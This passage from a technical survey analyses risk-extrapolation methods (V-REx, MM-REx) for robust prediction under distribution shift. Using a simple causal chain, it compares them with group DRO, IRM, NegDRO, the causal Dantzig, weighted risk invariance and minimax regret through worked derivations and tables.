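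For example, if the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 in the earlier chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, and an intervention sets $X_1$ to 0 and $X_2$ to 100, the rule $\frac57X_1+\frac27X_2$ predicts 28.6. Its mean squared error is about 817, compared with 1 for the causal rule.

This theorem uses an infinite set of environments, and Krueger and colleagues say they mean it only to give insight. They point out that even with all these environments, the predictor ERM learns depends on how much data comes from each. If almost all the data comes from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM still learns to use colour.

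Group DRO, which minimizes the highest risk across environments, would do as well as REx here, however, because the second step of the proof shows that every non-causal predictor has a higher worst-case risk than the causal one over the same environments. Theorem 2 is therefore an argument for having very varied environments, not for making risks equal. Only Theorem 1 shows that equalizing risks can achieve something group DRO can't.

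### One cause and one effect

The same chain shows what equal risk achieves with far fewer environments. Krueger and colleagues work out its risk for any noise levels. With all causal coefficients set to 1, the chain is

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2,$$

where the noise terms are independent, average zero and have variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor is $\hat Y=\alpha X_1+\beta X_2$. (Here $\beta$ is a coefficient, so $\kappa$ will stand for the V-REx penalty weight.) Substituting the three equations gives

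$$\hat Y-Y=(\alpha+\beta-1)N_1+(\beta-1)N_Y+\beta N_2.$$

Since the noise terms are independent, the mean squared error is the sum of their separate contributions:

$$R=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-\beta)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta^2\sigma_2^2.$$

The causal predictor has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, and its risk is $\sigma_Y^2$.

Suppose $N_2$ has variance 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other, and every other variance is 1. The two risks differ by $3\beta^2$, so they are equal only if $\beta=0$. With $\beta=0$, the risk is lowest at $\alpha=1$, so requiring exactly equal risks recovers the causal predictor from two environments.

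Methods that stop short of exact equality all choose $\alpha=1-\beta$, which removes the first term of the risk. What remains is $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^2v$, where $v$ is the variance of $N_2$. For any single $v$, the best coefficient is $\beta=1/(1+v)$. The methods differ only in the variance they prepare for:

- ERM averages the two risks, which amounts to a variance of 2.5.
- Group DRO minimizes the higher risk, so it prepares for a variance of 4.
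- MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ gives the environments weights of 2 and −1, so it prepares for a variance of 2 × 4 − 1 = 7.

| Method | β | Risk at v = 1 | Risk at v = 4 | Risk at v = 100 | Causal predictor is better when v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2/7 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 | 6 |
| Group DRO | 1/5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 | 9 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | 1/8 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 15 |
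| Exact equality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The last column comes from solving $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^2v>1$, which gives $v>2/\beta-1$. The causal predictor is worse than ERM in both training environments and stays worse until the variance passes 6, which is 1.5 times the largest variance seen in training. Beyond that, it does better than ERM by a wide and growing margin.

The causal predictor is not the best choice at any finite variance. At $v=100$, the best coefficient is 1/101, which gives a risk of 0.990. But the causal predictor's risk is only 1% higher, and using it doesn't require guessing how large the shift will be.

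### How slowly the penalties approach equality

For V-REx, the two risks differ by $3\beta^2$, so their variance is $\frac94\beta^4$. The objective becomes

$$2(1-\beta)^2+5\beta^2+\tfrac94\kappa\beta^4,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $14\beta+9\kappa\beta^3=4$. For a large $\kappa$ the cubic term dominates, so $\beta\approx(4/9\kappa)^{1/3}$. Making $\beta$ ten times smaller takes a penalty about a thousand times larger. MM-REx has $\beta=1/(5-3\lambda_{\min})$, so $\beta$ falls roughly in proportion as $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative.

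| V-REx penalty weight κ | β | λ_min with the same β | Risk at v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.286 | 0.5 | 8.67 |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.14 | 5.39 |
| 100 | 0.133 | −0.83 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | −3.1 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | −8.1 | 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0076 | −42 | 0.99 |

Even with a penalty weight of 10, V-REx is less conservative than group DRO. The penalty is weak when the coefficient on the spurious feature is small, because the risks are then nearly equal. At $\beta=0.1$, they differ by only 0.03.

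Sampling error makes this worse. With normal noise, it takes about 3,100 examples per environment to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.03. At $\beta=0.01$ the gap is 0.0003, and a standard error that small takes about 43 million examples. Detecting a coefficient one-tenth the size therefore takes roughly 10,000 times the data. In ordinary regression it takes 100 times the data, which reduces standard errors by a factor of 10.

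### Two environments that agree on a spurious predictor

Two environments were enough above because only $N_2$ changed. Now let the variances of $N_1$ and $N_2$ be 1 and 4 in environment A, and 4 and 1 in environment B. The noise in $Y$ still has variance 1 in both. The difference between the risks is

$$R_A-R_B=3\beta^2-3(\alpha+\beta-1)^2.$$

This is zero when $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=1-2\beta$, so the equal-risk predictors form two lines that cross at the causal predictor. On both lines the risk is $6\beta^2-2\beta+1$, which is lowest at $\beta=1/6$. The two predictors with that $\beta$, one with $\alpha=1$ and the other with $\alpha=2/3$, have a risk of 5/6 in both environments, below the causal predictor's 1. Choosing the lowest-risk predictor among those with exactly equal risks therefore selects one of these two, and both use the spurious feature.

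Relying on $X_2$ adds more to the risk in environment A, where $N_2$ is noisier, while a wrong coefficient on $X_1$ adds more in environment B, where $X_1$ varies more. The predictor's coefficient on $X_1$ is wrong by just enough for these differences to cancel, so its risk is the same in both environments.

This mistake's only benefit is that it makes the risks equal. The predictor halfway between the two solutions, with $\alpha=5/6$ and $\beta=1/6$, removes the mistake and has a lower risk in both training environments and for every other combination of noise variances.

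| Predictor (α, β) | A: variances 1 and 4 | B: variances 4 and 1 | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (5/7, 2/7) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 8.67 |
| Equal risk (2/3, 1/6) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 3.50 |
| Halfway (5/6, 1/6) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3.47 |
| Causal (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A stronger penalty does not solve the problem. As the V-REx penalty weight rises from 0 to 40, $\beta$ falls from 2/7 to 1/6, which gives the halfway predictor. Above 40, $\beta$ stays at 1/6, and increasing the weight only moves $\alpha$ away from its best value. MM-REx also reaches the halfway predictor, at $\lambda_{\min}=-1/3$, but jumps to the equal-risk predictors at any lower value.

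The result is partly defensible under REx's own assumption that test environments continue the pattern of change seen in training. The equal-risk predictor has a risk of $(\sigma_1^2+25+\sigma_2^2)/36$, and the two variances add up to 5 in both training environments. If the test environment continues the same trade-off, with variances such as 0.5 and 4.5, the risk is still 5/6, and the causal predictor is still worse. Using the spurious feature does harm only if the test environment changes in a new way that makes the variances add up to more than 11. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that relationships other than the causal one can be both invariant and more predictive, depending on which environments are possible.

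A suitable third environment removes the spurious solution. Equal risk in A and B requires $(\alpha+\beta-1)^2=\beta^2$. If a third environment has variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, equality with the other two also requires

$$\beta^2(s_1+s_2-5)=0.$$

So any third environment whose variances don't add up to 5 forces $\beta$ to zero, and then $\alpha$ must be 1. Variances of 1 and 1 would work, because the spurious predictor's risk would be 0.75 instead of 0.83. Variances of 2 and 3 would not help, because that environment has the same second moments as a mixture of A and B. Variances that add up to 5.1 would work in theory, but the spurious predictor's risk would differ by less than 0.003, which would be hard to detect.

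### How many environments are enough?

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this kind of calculation to any number of inputs. Its method, NegDRO, minimizes the MM-REx objective for linear predictors under squared loss, with $\gamma$ in place of $-\lambda_{\min}$. The paper mistakenly describes MM-REx as minimizing the variance of the risks, which is V-REx. The environments add shifts or noise to the inputs, and the label's own noise keeps the same variance. Hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the label.

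In this setting, each risk has the form

$$R_e=\sigma_Y^2+2h^\top u+u^\top(H+D_e)u,$$

where $u$ is zero only for the causal predictor, and $D_e$ records how strongly environment $e$ shifts the inputs. The vector $h$ and the matrix $H$ are the same everywhere, so they cancel when we subtract one risk from another. In the chain above, $u$ consists of $\alpha+\beta-1$ and $\beta$, and the variances of $N_1$ and $N_2$ play the role of $D_e$.

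Wang and colleagues prove that only the causal predictor has equal risks across environments if there are two separate groups of environments such that a weighted average of the shifts in the first group is stronger in every direction than a weighted average of the shifts in the second. With the same weights, every non-causal predictor then has a higher average risk in the first group than in the second, so its risks can't all be equal. A researcher doesn't need to know the groups or the weights, only that they exist.

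A and B fail this test because A has more noise in one place and B has more in the other. Adding a third environment with variances of 1 and 1 makes the set pass, since the variances of A and B average 2.5 in both places. Two environments are enough for any number of inputs if one shifts everything more strongly than the other. In the chain, variances of 1 and 1 in one environment and 4 and 4 in the other leave only the causal predictor.

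Having more environments than this doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, three environments each shift a different input by the same amount, and several predictors have equal risk across all three. Adding a fourth, undisturbed environment would solve the problem, because the average of the three shifted ones exceeds it in every direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when each environment shifts at most one input.

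| Result | Interventions | Environments for p inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Each input held at three values | 3p |
| Krueger and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Every possible intervention | Infinitely many |
| Wang and colleagues | One environment shifts all inputs more strongly | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | One shifted input per environment, plus an undisturbed environment | p + 1 |

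These counts don't conflict, because they apply to different interventions. Theorem 1 allows any distinct fixed values, while the two-environment result depends on one environment being more variable in every direction.

Work on other forms of invariance also finds that the kind of variation between environments matters more than the number of environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies when a fixed relation between features and label identifies the stable features. In its setting, no amount of data can identify them if the average values of the spurious features are the same in every environment. It is sufficient for the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction. Covering $d$ directions takes at least $d+1$ environments, because $m$ environments can differ in at most $m-1$ independent directions. Fewer environments can be enough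 when the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), which looks for a stable set of inputs, has to rule out cases where spurious inputs exactly compensate for omitted stable ones. The equal-risk predictor in A and B shows a similar cancellation.

### Inputs that never vary

Equal risk can also single out the causal predictor when some inputs never change, but only in combination with the lowest-risk rule. The chain shows when this succeeds.

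| Variances of N₁ and N₂ in the two environments | Equal-risk predictors | Lowest-risk choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1, 4 | β = 0, any α | Causal |
| 1, 1 and 4, 1 | α + β = 1 | α = β = 1/2, with a risk of 0.5 |
| 1, 1 and 4, 4 | Causal only | Causal |
| 1, 4 and 4, 1 | α = 1 or α = 1 − 2β | β = 1/6, with a risk of 0.83 |

In the first row, requiring equal risk removes the effect $X_2$ from the predictor, and minimizing the risk then finds the right coefficient for the cause. In the second row, where EQRM also fails, only the cause changes, and minimizing the risk leads away from the causal predictor.

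Wang and colleagues prove a general version of the first row. They assume that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, that shifts to the label's direct effects are uncorrelated with the other shifts, and that some weighted average of the environments is at least as variable as the plain average in every direction. Under these conditions, only the label's direct effects have to vary enough, and the other inputs can stay undisturbed. The recovery result for EQRM similarly requires less variation from inputs that aren't effects of the label. In practice, this helps only if the effects are among the inputs that vary, which is hard to check without knowing which inputs are effects.

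The guarantee is also much weaker when only the effects vary. Halving the bound's sampling-error term then takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times when every direction varies enough, and the bound on training steps grows by a factor of about a million. Wang and colleagues say that these rates may not be the best possible.

### Finding the predictor by gradient descent

Training may not find the causal predictor even when the objective identifies it. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that negative weights can make an objective non-convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in their linear setting, which has a causal structure that the worst-case examples lacked, as long as the shifts are varied enough. Every point where the gradient of the objective vanishes is then close to the causal predictor, and the remaining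 distance shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+m\gamma)$ for $m$ environments, apart from sampling error.

A test on simulated data used four environments, with 5,000 examples in each, and between 5 and 120 inputs. NegDRO was the only method that stayed close to the true coefficients throughout. EILLS, a method that searches through subsets of the inputs, was more accurate with up to 20 inputs but reached the 30-minute time limit with 25 or more. The data followed the additive-shift model that the theory assumes, so the test provides little evidence of how well NegDRO works when that model is wrong.

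In another simulation, the error fell roughly as $0.8\,n^{-1/4}$ for sample sizes $n$ from 500 to 20,000, which gives about 0.07 at 20,000. We would expect this slow rate if the risk gap is proportional to the square of the coefficient. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

### Matching more than the risk

Comparing two risks gives one equation, however many coefficients there are. The *causal Dantzig*, a method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets one equation per input. It requires the average product of each input and the prediction error to be the same in both environments. For A and B, the equation for $X_1$ is

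$$-(\alpha+\beta-1)=-4(\alpha+\beta-1),$$

which forces $\alpha+\beta=1$. The equation for $X_2$ then forces $\beta=0$. So the causal Dantzig recovers the causal predictor from the same two environments in which equal risk fails.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a generalized version that uses *stationary points* of the risk difference instead of points where the difference is zero. At a stationary point, small changes in the coefficients leave the difference unchanged to first order. The difference $3\beta^2-3(\alpha+\beta-1)^2$ is zero along two lines, but its only stationary point is where they cross, at the causal predictor.

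REx has the advantage when only $N_2$ changes. The risk difference is then $3\beta^2$, which is stationary at $\beta=0$ for every $\alpha$, so the causal Dantzig can't determine the coefficient on the cause. REx can, because it also minimizes the risk. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four inputs and 10,000 examples per environment. The causal Dantzig missed the true coefficients when the environments shifted only the input caused by the label, or shifted the other inputs very weakly. NegDRO came close to them in both cases.

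*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proposes a different condition. Within each environment, the mean squared error must be the same at every value of the prediction, but its level may differ between environments. With normal noise, the prediction error must therefore be uncorrelated with the prediction. The causal predictor meets this condition in A and B, and both spurious equal-risk predictors fail it. But a predictor with $\alpha\approx0.86$ and $\beta=1/6$ also meets it in both environments, and its risks of 0.81 and 0.73 are lower than the causal predictor's. Picking out the causal predictor with this condition therefore also requires more variation than A and B provide.

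## When some environments are harder than others

The theorems by Krueger and colleagues assume that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. When some environments are harder than others, this assumption fails and REx penalizes the causal predictor. This is the main objection in principle to REx.

An environment can be harder because its labels are noisier, for example if one hospital records diagnoses less carefully than another. It can also be harder because it contains more of the inputs that are difficult in every environment. Reweighting the data can correct for differences in the mix of inputs, but not for differences in label noise.

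### Noisier labels and the anti-causal predictor

In the chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$ with causal coefficients of 1, the predictor $\hat Y=\alpha X_1+\beta X_2$ has the risk

$$R=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-\beta)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta^2\sigma_2^2,$$

as the previous section derived. Suppose the label noise $\sigma_Y^2$ is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other, while the other two variances are 1 in both. The risks then differ by $3(1-\beta)^2$, so they are equal only at $\beta=1$. What remains is $\alpha^2+1$, which is lowest at $\alpha=0$. REx therefore selects $\hat Y=X_2$, the *anti-causal predictor*, which uses only the effect of the label. Since $X_2$ is $Y$ plus some noise of its own, this predictor's error doesn't depend on how noisy the label is.

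| Method | β | Risk, label noise 1 | Risk, label noise 4 | Label noise rises to 100 | Noise in X₂ rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| ERM | 5/7 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 | 51.1 |
| Group DRO | 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 | 64.0 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | 7/8 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 76.6 |
| Exact equality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

(In the last two columns, the other variances are all 1.)

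The more a method extrapolates here, the more it relies on the effect (the spurious feature). In one sense REx still works as intended, because the training environments differ in label noise and further changes in that noise do not affect the equal-risk predictor's risk. But for someone trying to remove spurious features, REx makes the problem worse, since its predictor relies on the spurious feature even more than ERM's does.

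This happens in the example Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM, where the cause and the label noise both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Equal risk again requires $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. IRM avoids this problem because it requires only the label's average value given its causes to stay the same across environments, rather than the whole distribution, as REx does.

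Sometimes no linear predictor has equal risks across environments. If the noise variances of the label and of $X_2$ both rise from 1 to 4 between two environments, the gap between the two risks is $3(1-\beta)^2+3\beta^2$, which is never below 1.5. A very strong penalty then leads to $\beta=1/2$, which minimizes the gap but has no causal meaning.

### Tests on simulated data

Krueger and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the label has several causes and several effects. They measured the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients, averaged over seven trials. The true coefficients on the effects are zero.

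| What varies between environments | Coefficients on | IRM | REx | REx with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Noise in the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| Noise in the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| Noise in the label | Effects | 0.10 | 19.15 | 1.04 |
| Noise in the label, with causes and effects mixed together in the inputs | Causes | 0.039 | 7.76 | 0.86 |

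REx does about as well as IRM when only the noise in the effects varies, including in versions with a hidden common cause. It does far worse when the label noise varies. An error of 19.15 means that the coefficients on the effects were typically wrong by about 4.4.

The simple chain doesn't fully explain these numbers. It predicts that the coefficients on the causes will fall to zero, but in the unmixed task they were nearly right, with an error of 0.039. Large coefficients on the effects are possible in theory, because if $Y$ affects $X_2$ with strength $w$ instead of 1, equal risks require $\beta=1/w$. A strength of 0.23 would give a coefficient of about 4.4. But training may also have stopped at a predictor that doesn't have equal risks.

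The last column shows the results of an attempted fix. Krueger and colleagues subtracted a *baseline*, the variance of the label in each environment, from that environment's risk before comparing the risks. This amounts to comparing how much of the label's variance the model explains. The largest error fell from 19.15 to 1.04, but the errors on the tasks that REx had solved rose from below 0.01 to around 1.

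The chain shows why this baseline is unreliable. It works if only the label noise changes, because the adjusted risks are then equal at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$, and minimizing the risk selects the causal predictor. But the label's variance also includes variation from $X_1$, which a good model should explain. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the label's variance is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, and the causal rule's risks are 10 and 20. Subtracting the baseline gives −10 and −20, still unequal. A model that always predicts zero has risks of 20 and 40, so its adjusted risks are both zero. No predictor with equal adjusted risks does better than always predicting zero.

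The right baseline for each environment would be its irreducible noise, which is the causal predictor's risk in that environment. Nobody knows that risk without already knowing the causal predictor.

Krueger and colleagues reply that it is "not overly restrictive" to rule out interventions on the label. They think a suitable variant of REx could work under IRM's weaker assumption, but leave that variant to future work. Their restriction is common. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes causal approaches in general as holding the label's mechanism fixed while allowing any intervention on the inputs, though it notes an exception that lets the label's noise variance change.

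The reply is reasonable for a theorem about causes but less convincing in practice. Environments are often separate data sources with their own annotators and instruments, and careless annotation changes only the label noise. A user can't easily tell whether a gap in risk comes from label noise or from a spurious feature.

### A changing mix of easy and hard inputs

Risks can also differ under pure covariate shift, as in the toy problem with three inputs. Suppose that the best predictor errs on 5% of easy inputs and 35% of hard ones, and that easy inputs make up 80% of environment A and 40% of environment B. Its error rates are

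$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.35=0.11\quad\text{in A},\qquad 0.4\times0.05+0.6\times0.35=0.23\quad\text{in B}.$$

A predictor with an error rate of $a$ on easy inputs and $b$ on hard ones has equal risk in A and B only if $0.8a+0.2b=0.4a+0.6b$, which means $a=b$. Since $b$ can't go below 35%, the model has to get 35% of the easy inputs wrong too. Its error rate then triples in A and rises by half in B, without improving on either kind of input.

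Weaker penalties may leave the predictor unchanged. The worst case in MM-REx is an extrapolated environment where the share of easy inputs is $0.4+0.4\lambda_{\min}$. When $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below $-1$, this share is negative, so the objective improves when the model makes more mistakes on easy inputs. MM-REx therefore starts to make the predictor worse exactly when the extrapolated environment becomes impossible. V-REx starts to do so when its penalty weight $\kappa$ exceeds 50. The error rate on easy inputs is then $0.35-15/\kappa$, which is 20% at $\kappa=100$.

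A more serious problem arises if a spurious feature offers an easier way to equalize the risks. Suppose a colour rule errs on 20% of inputs in both environments. Of the two rules, ERM would select the correct predictor, because its average error rate is only 17%. V-REx switches to the colour rule once $\kappa$ exceeds about 17, well below the value at which it starts to make worse predictions on the easy inputs. Group DRO also selects the colour rule, because its 20% error rate is lower than the correct predictor's 23% in B. If the link between colour and label then reverses, the colour rule is wrong 80% of the time.

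This problem has a neat solution if we know which inputs are easy. Weight each example in A by how common its type is in B, and each example in B by how common its type is in A. The weighted risks of the best predictor are

$$0.8\times0.4\times0.05+0.2\times0.6\times0.35=0.058\quad\text{in A},$$

$$0.4\times0.8\times0.05+0.6\times0.2\times0.35=0.058\quad\text{in B}.$$

The two weighted risks are equal because each type of input now counts in proportion to the product of its two frequencies, which is the same in both sums. A rule that follows a varying colour still has different weighted risks in the two environments. If it errs on 20% of both easy and hard inputs in A, and 10% of both in B, its weighted risks are 0.088 and 0.044.

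### Weighted Risk Invariance

In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) turn this weighting into a training method, WRI. They split the input into spurious features and invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The distribution of the invariant features can still differ between environments. For example, some hospitals see more smokers than others, although smoking has the same effect on lung cancer risk in all of them.

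Take any two weighting functions that satisfy $a(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_i(x_{\text{inv}})=b(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_j(x_{\text{inv}})$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the densities of the invariant features in environments $i$ and $j$. A model satisfies *weighted risk invariance* if

$$\mathbb E_{P_i}[a(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x),y)]=\mathbb E_{P_j}[b(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Every model that ignores the spurious features satisfies this condition. Its expected loss at a given $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in both environments, so both sides are the integral of that loss against the same weighted density.

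Setting $a=1$ and $b=p_i/p_j$ makes environment $j$ resemble environment $i$. In the example, B's easy inputs get a weight of 2 and its hard inputs a weight of 1/3, which brings its risk to 0.11, the same as A's. But these ratios become very large where an input is rare in one environment and common in the other. Wong and colleagues instead set $a=p_j$ and $b=p_i$, as in the calculation that gave 0.058. Writing $R_{i,j}$ for the risk in environment $i$ weighted by $p_j$, the objective is

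$$\sum_e R_e+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}(R_{i,j}-R_{j,i})^2.$$

With uniform weights, the penalty becomes the one in V-REx, up to a constant factor.

The converse, that a model whose weighted risks are equal across environments must ignore the spurious features, needs more assumptions. Wong and colleagues prove it for linear regression when there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are varied enough. The second condition rules out trivial cases, such as weights that are zero everywhere. It holds with probability 1 for density ratios, and they conjecture that it also holds for other weights, including the ones they use in practice.

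The theorem assumes that the label is equally noisy for every input, so it doesn't cover the easy and hard inputs that motivate the method. It does cover the cancellation problem from the previous section, where environment A had more noise in the effect and environment B had more variation in the cause. Weighting by the densities of $X_1$ makes a wrong coefficient on $X_1$ raise the risk by the same amount in both environments. The weighted risks then differ only by a multiple of $\beta^2$, so they are equal only if $\beta=0$.

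WRI can't correct for label noise that changes between environments. If the noise in $Y$ differs, the weighted risks in the chain differ by a multiple of $(1-\beta)^2$, and requiring them to be equal again selects the anti-causal predictor.

### Learning the densities

The weights depend on the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues try to learn both together by alternating between two updates:

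1. With the densities fixed, update the predictor to lower the training risks and the penalty.
2. With the predictor fixed, update a separate density model for each environment, usually several times.

The density models could remove the penalty by shrinking all their outputs towards zero, so the objective has an extra term that discourages low densities. The outputs are also kept within a fixed range, because otherwise the size of the penalty varied so much that $\lambda$ was hard to choose.

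This is resource-intensive and somewhat fragile. Densities are hard to estimate with many features, and WRI comes with no guarantee that the alternation converges. If two environments have no invariant features in common, the weights are zero and the penalty has no effect. In the benchmark experiments, WRI also adds eleven settings to tune, including the learning rate of the density models and the limits on their outputs. In a test with one invariant and one spurious feature, both Gaussian, the weight on the spurious feature fell to zero even though training began with densities computed from both features. But that test used exact densities, which are rarely available.

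### How WRI compares with V-REx

In a simple simulation by Wong and colleagues, a shift in the invariant feature makes one training environment harder than the other. The label is 1 when the feature plus standard normal noise is positive, so inputs with a feature value near zero are the hardest to classify. The feature has a standard deviation of 2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so even the best classifier based on this feature errs about 15% of the time in the first and 35% in the second. Weighted risk invariance (WRI) came closest to this classifier. Wong and colleagues used a V-REx penalty weight of only 1 because larger values led to what they call an absurd solution.

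They also made two variants of Colored MNIST. In HCMNIST, the label flips with probability 5% for the easy digits (0, 1, 5 and 6) and 25% for the others. HCMNIST-CS also changes the mix of digits, placing 65% of the easy digits in the first training environment, 5% in the second and the rest in the test environment. Easy digits make up roughly 78% of the first environment and 6% of the second. A classifier that identified every digit correctly would have error rates of about 9% and 24% in these two environments. That gap is wider than the one in the original task between the colour rule's error rates of 20% and 10%.

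On a simplified version with only two features, digit and colour, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a predictor that used the digit and 0.0004 for one that used the colour. V-REx therefore favoured colour. The WRI penalties were zero for the digit and 0.0008 for the colour. The results on the images were:

| Test accuracy (%) | HCMNIST | HCMNIST-CS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
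| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

V-REx lost about nine points of accuracy when the mix of digits changed, while WRI lost almost nothing. But WRI was already nearly eight points ahead on HCMNIST, where a model that reads the digits perfectly has the same risk in every environment, so V-REx should have no disadvantage. The change in the mix of digits therefore doesn't explain about half of WRI's final 16.5-point lead. IRM also lost accuracy, although in theory a changing mix of inputs shouldn't affect it. The authors attribute this to the amount of data IRM needs. They chose the settings for every method using validation data from the test environment, which someone deploying a model wouldn't have.

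The evidence is weaker in a simulation with ten invariant and ten spurious inputs, where WRI averaged 54.8% and V-REx 53.0% across increasing distances between the environments' invariant features. WRI led by 3.4 points when the invariant features had the same distribution in every environment, but trailed by 0.7 points at the largest distance. If the weighting caused the lead, we would expect the lead to grow with the distance.

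On the five image collections from DomainBed, WRI averaged 62.5%, ERM 62.0% and V-REx 61.0%. Nearly all of WRI's lead over V-REx came from DomainNet. Without DomainNet, WRI averaged 69.9% and V-REx 69.6%. The authors trained small networks on features extracted by an ERM network. They estimated densities for all of those features without trying to isolate the invariant ones, because this gave the most consistent results. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether WRI can find invariant features in real images.

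### Subtracting the best achievable risk

Instead of reweighting the inputs, one can compare each risk with the lowest risk that any available model achieves in that environment. The difference is the model's *regret* there. (The repeated game in the sceptical case used the same word for a total over many rounds.) Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimize the highest regret:

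$$\min_f\max_e\Bigl(R_e(f)-\min_{f'}R_e(f')\Bigr).$$

They illustrate this with an example of estimating an average. One environment always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate must be either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

| Estimate | Risk, constant environment | Risk, random environment | Regret, constant environment | Regret, random environment |
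|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better choice overall. Group DRO selects 0.6 because it lowers the loss by 0.03 in the random environment, where most of the loss is unavoidable. V-REx also selects 0.6 once $\kappa$ exceeds about 11.5, because the risks are almost equal there. Minimizing the highest regret gives 0.3.

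Regret would also solve the problem of easy and hard inputs, since the best predictor has zero regret in both environments. It requires several things that REx doesn't:

- A separate best-fitting model for each environment, to estimate the lowest achievable risk.
- A procedure that can find the best model for any weighting of the data. Agarwal and Zhang call it repeatedly, raising the weight of the environments with the highest regret each time.
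- Possible test distributions that are reweightings of the training data, with non-negative weights below a known limit.

The last requirement means their method doesn't extrapolate as REx does. Their solution always matches ERM's on some mixture of the allowed distributions. A large network may also reach almost zero training loss in every environment, so the lowest risk is informative only if it is measured on held-out data.

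Regret can mislead when the best model for one environment is useless in the others. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one model has risks of 0 and 1 in two environments, a second has 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has slightly more than 0.5 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second. The third model is arguably the best choice, and group DRO selects it. Minimizing the highest regret selects the second model, because regret in the first environment is measured against the first model's risk of 0, which makes the third model's highest regret slightly more than 0.5, while the second's is exactly 0.5.

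Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid fitting a separate model for each environment. For squared loss, the risk is the average squared distance from the true conditional average $h_0(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid x]$ plus the label noise. They have a second model $g$ look for patterns in the prediction errors by maximizing

$$\mathbb E_{P_e}\bigl[2(Y-f(X))\,g(X)-g(X)^2\bigr].$$

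Label noise averages out because no function of the input can predict it. If $g$ is flexible enough to match $h_0-f$, the maximum equals the squared distance from $f$ to $h_0$. The reported performance on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, is similar to that of the regret method, with less computation.

Extra knowledge about the test environment can make regret much harder to minimize. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) considers learners who have unlabelled inputs from the test environment and prior information about how it relates to the source environments. It shows that minimizing regret becomes NP-hard when that information takes the form of general convex constraints, and proposes a reward-based objective instead.

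None of these corrections removes spurious features, because the best model in each training environment usually relies on them. In the chain with label noise of 1 and 4, the lowest achievable risks are 0.5 and 0.8, and a predictor must use $X_2$ to reach them. The causal predictor ignores $X_2$, so its regrets are 0.5 and 3.2. The value of $\beta$ that minimizes the highest regret is about 0.68, only slightly below ERM's 0.71. The conditional average $h_0$ also relies on spurious features, since it uses every input that helps to predict the label.

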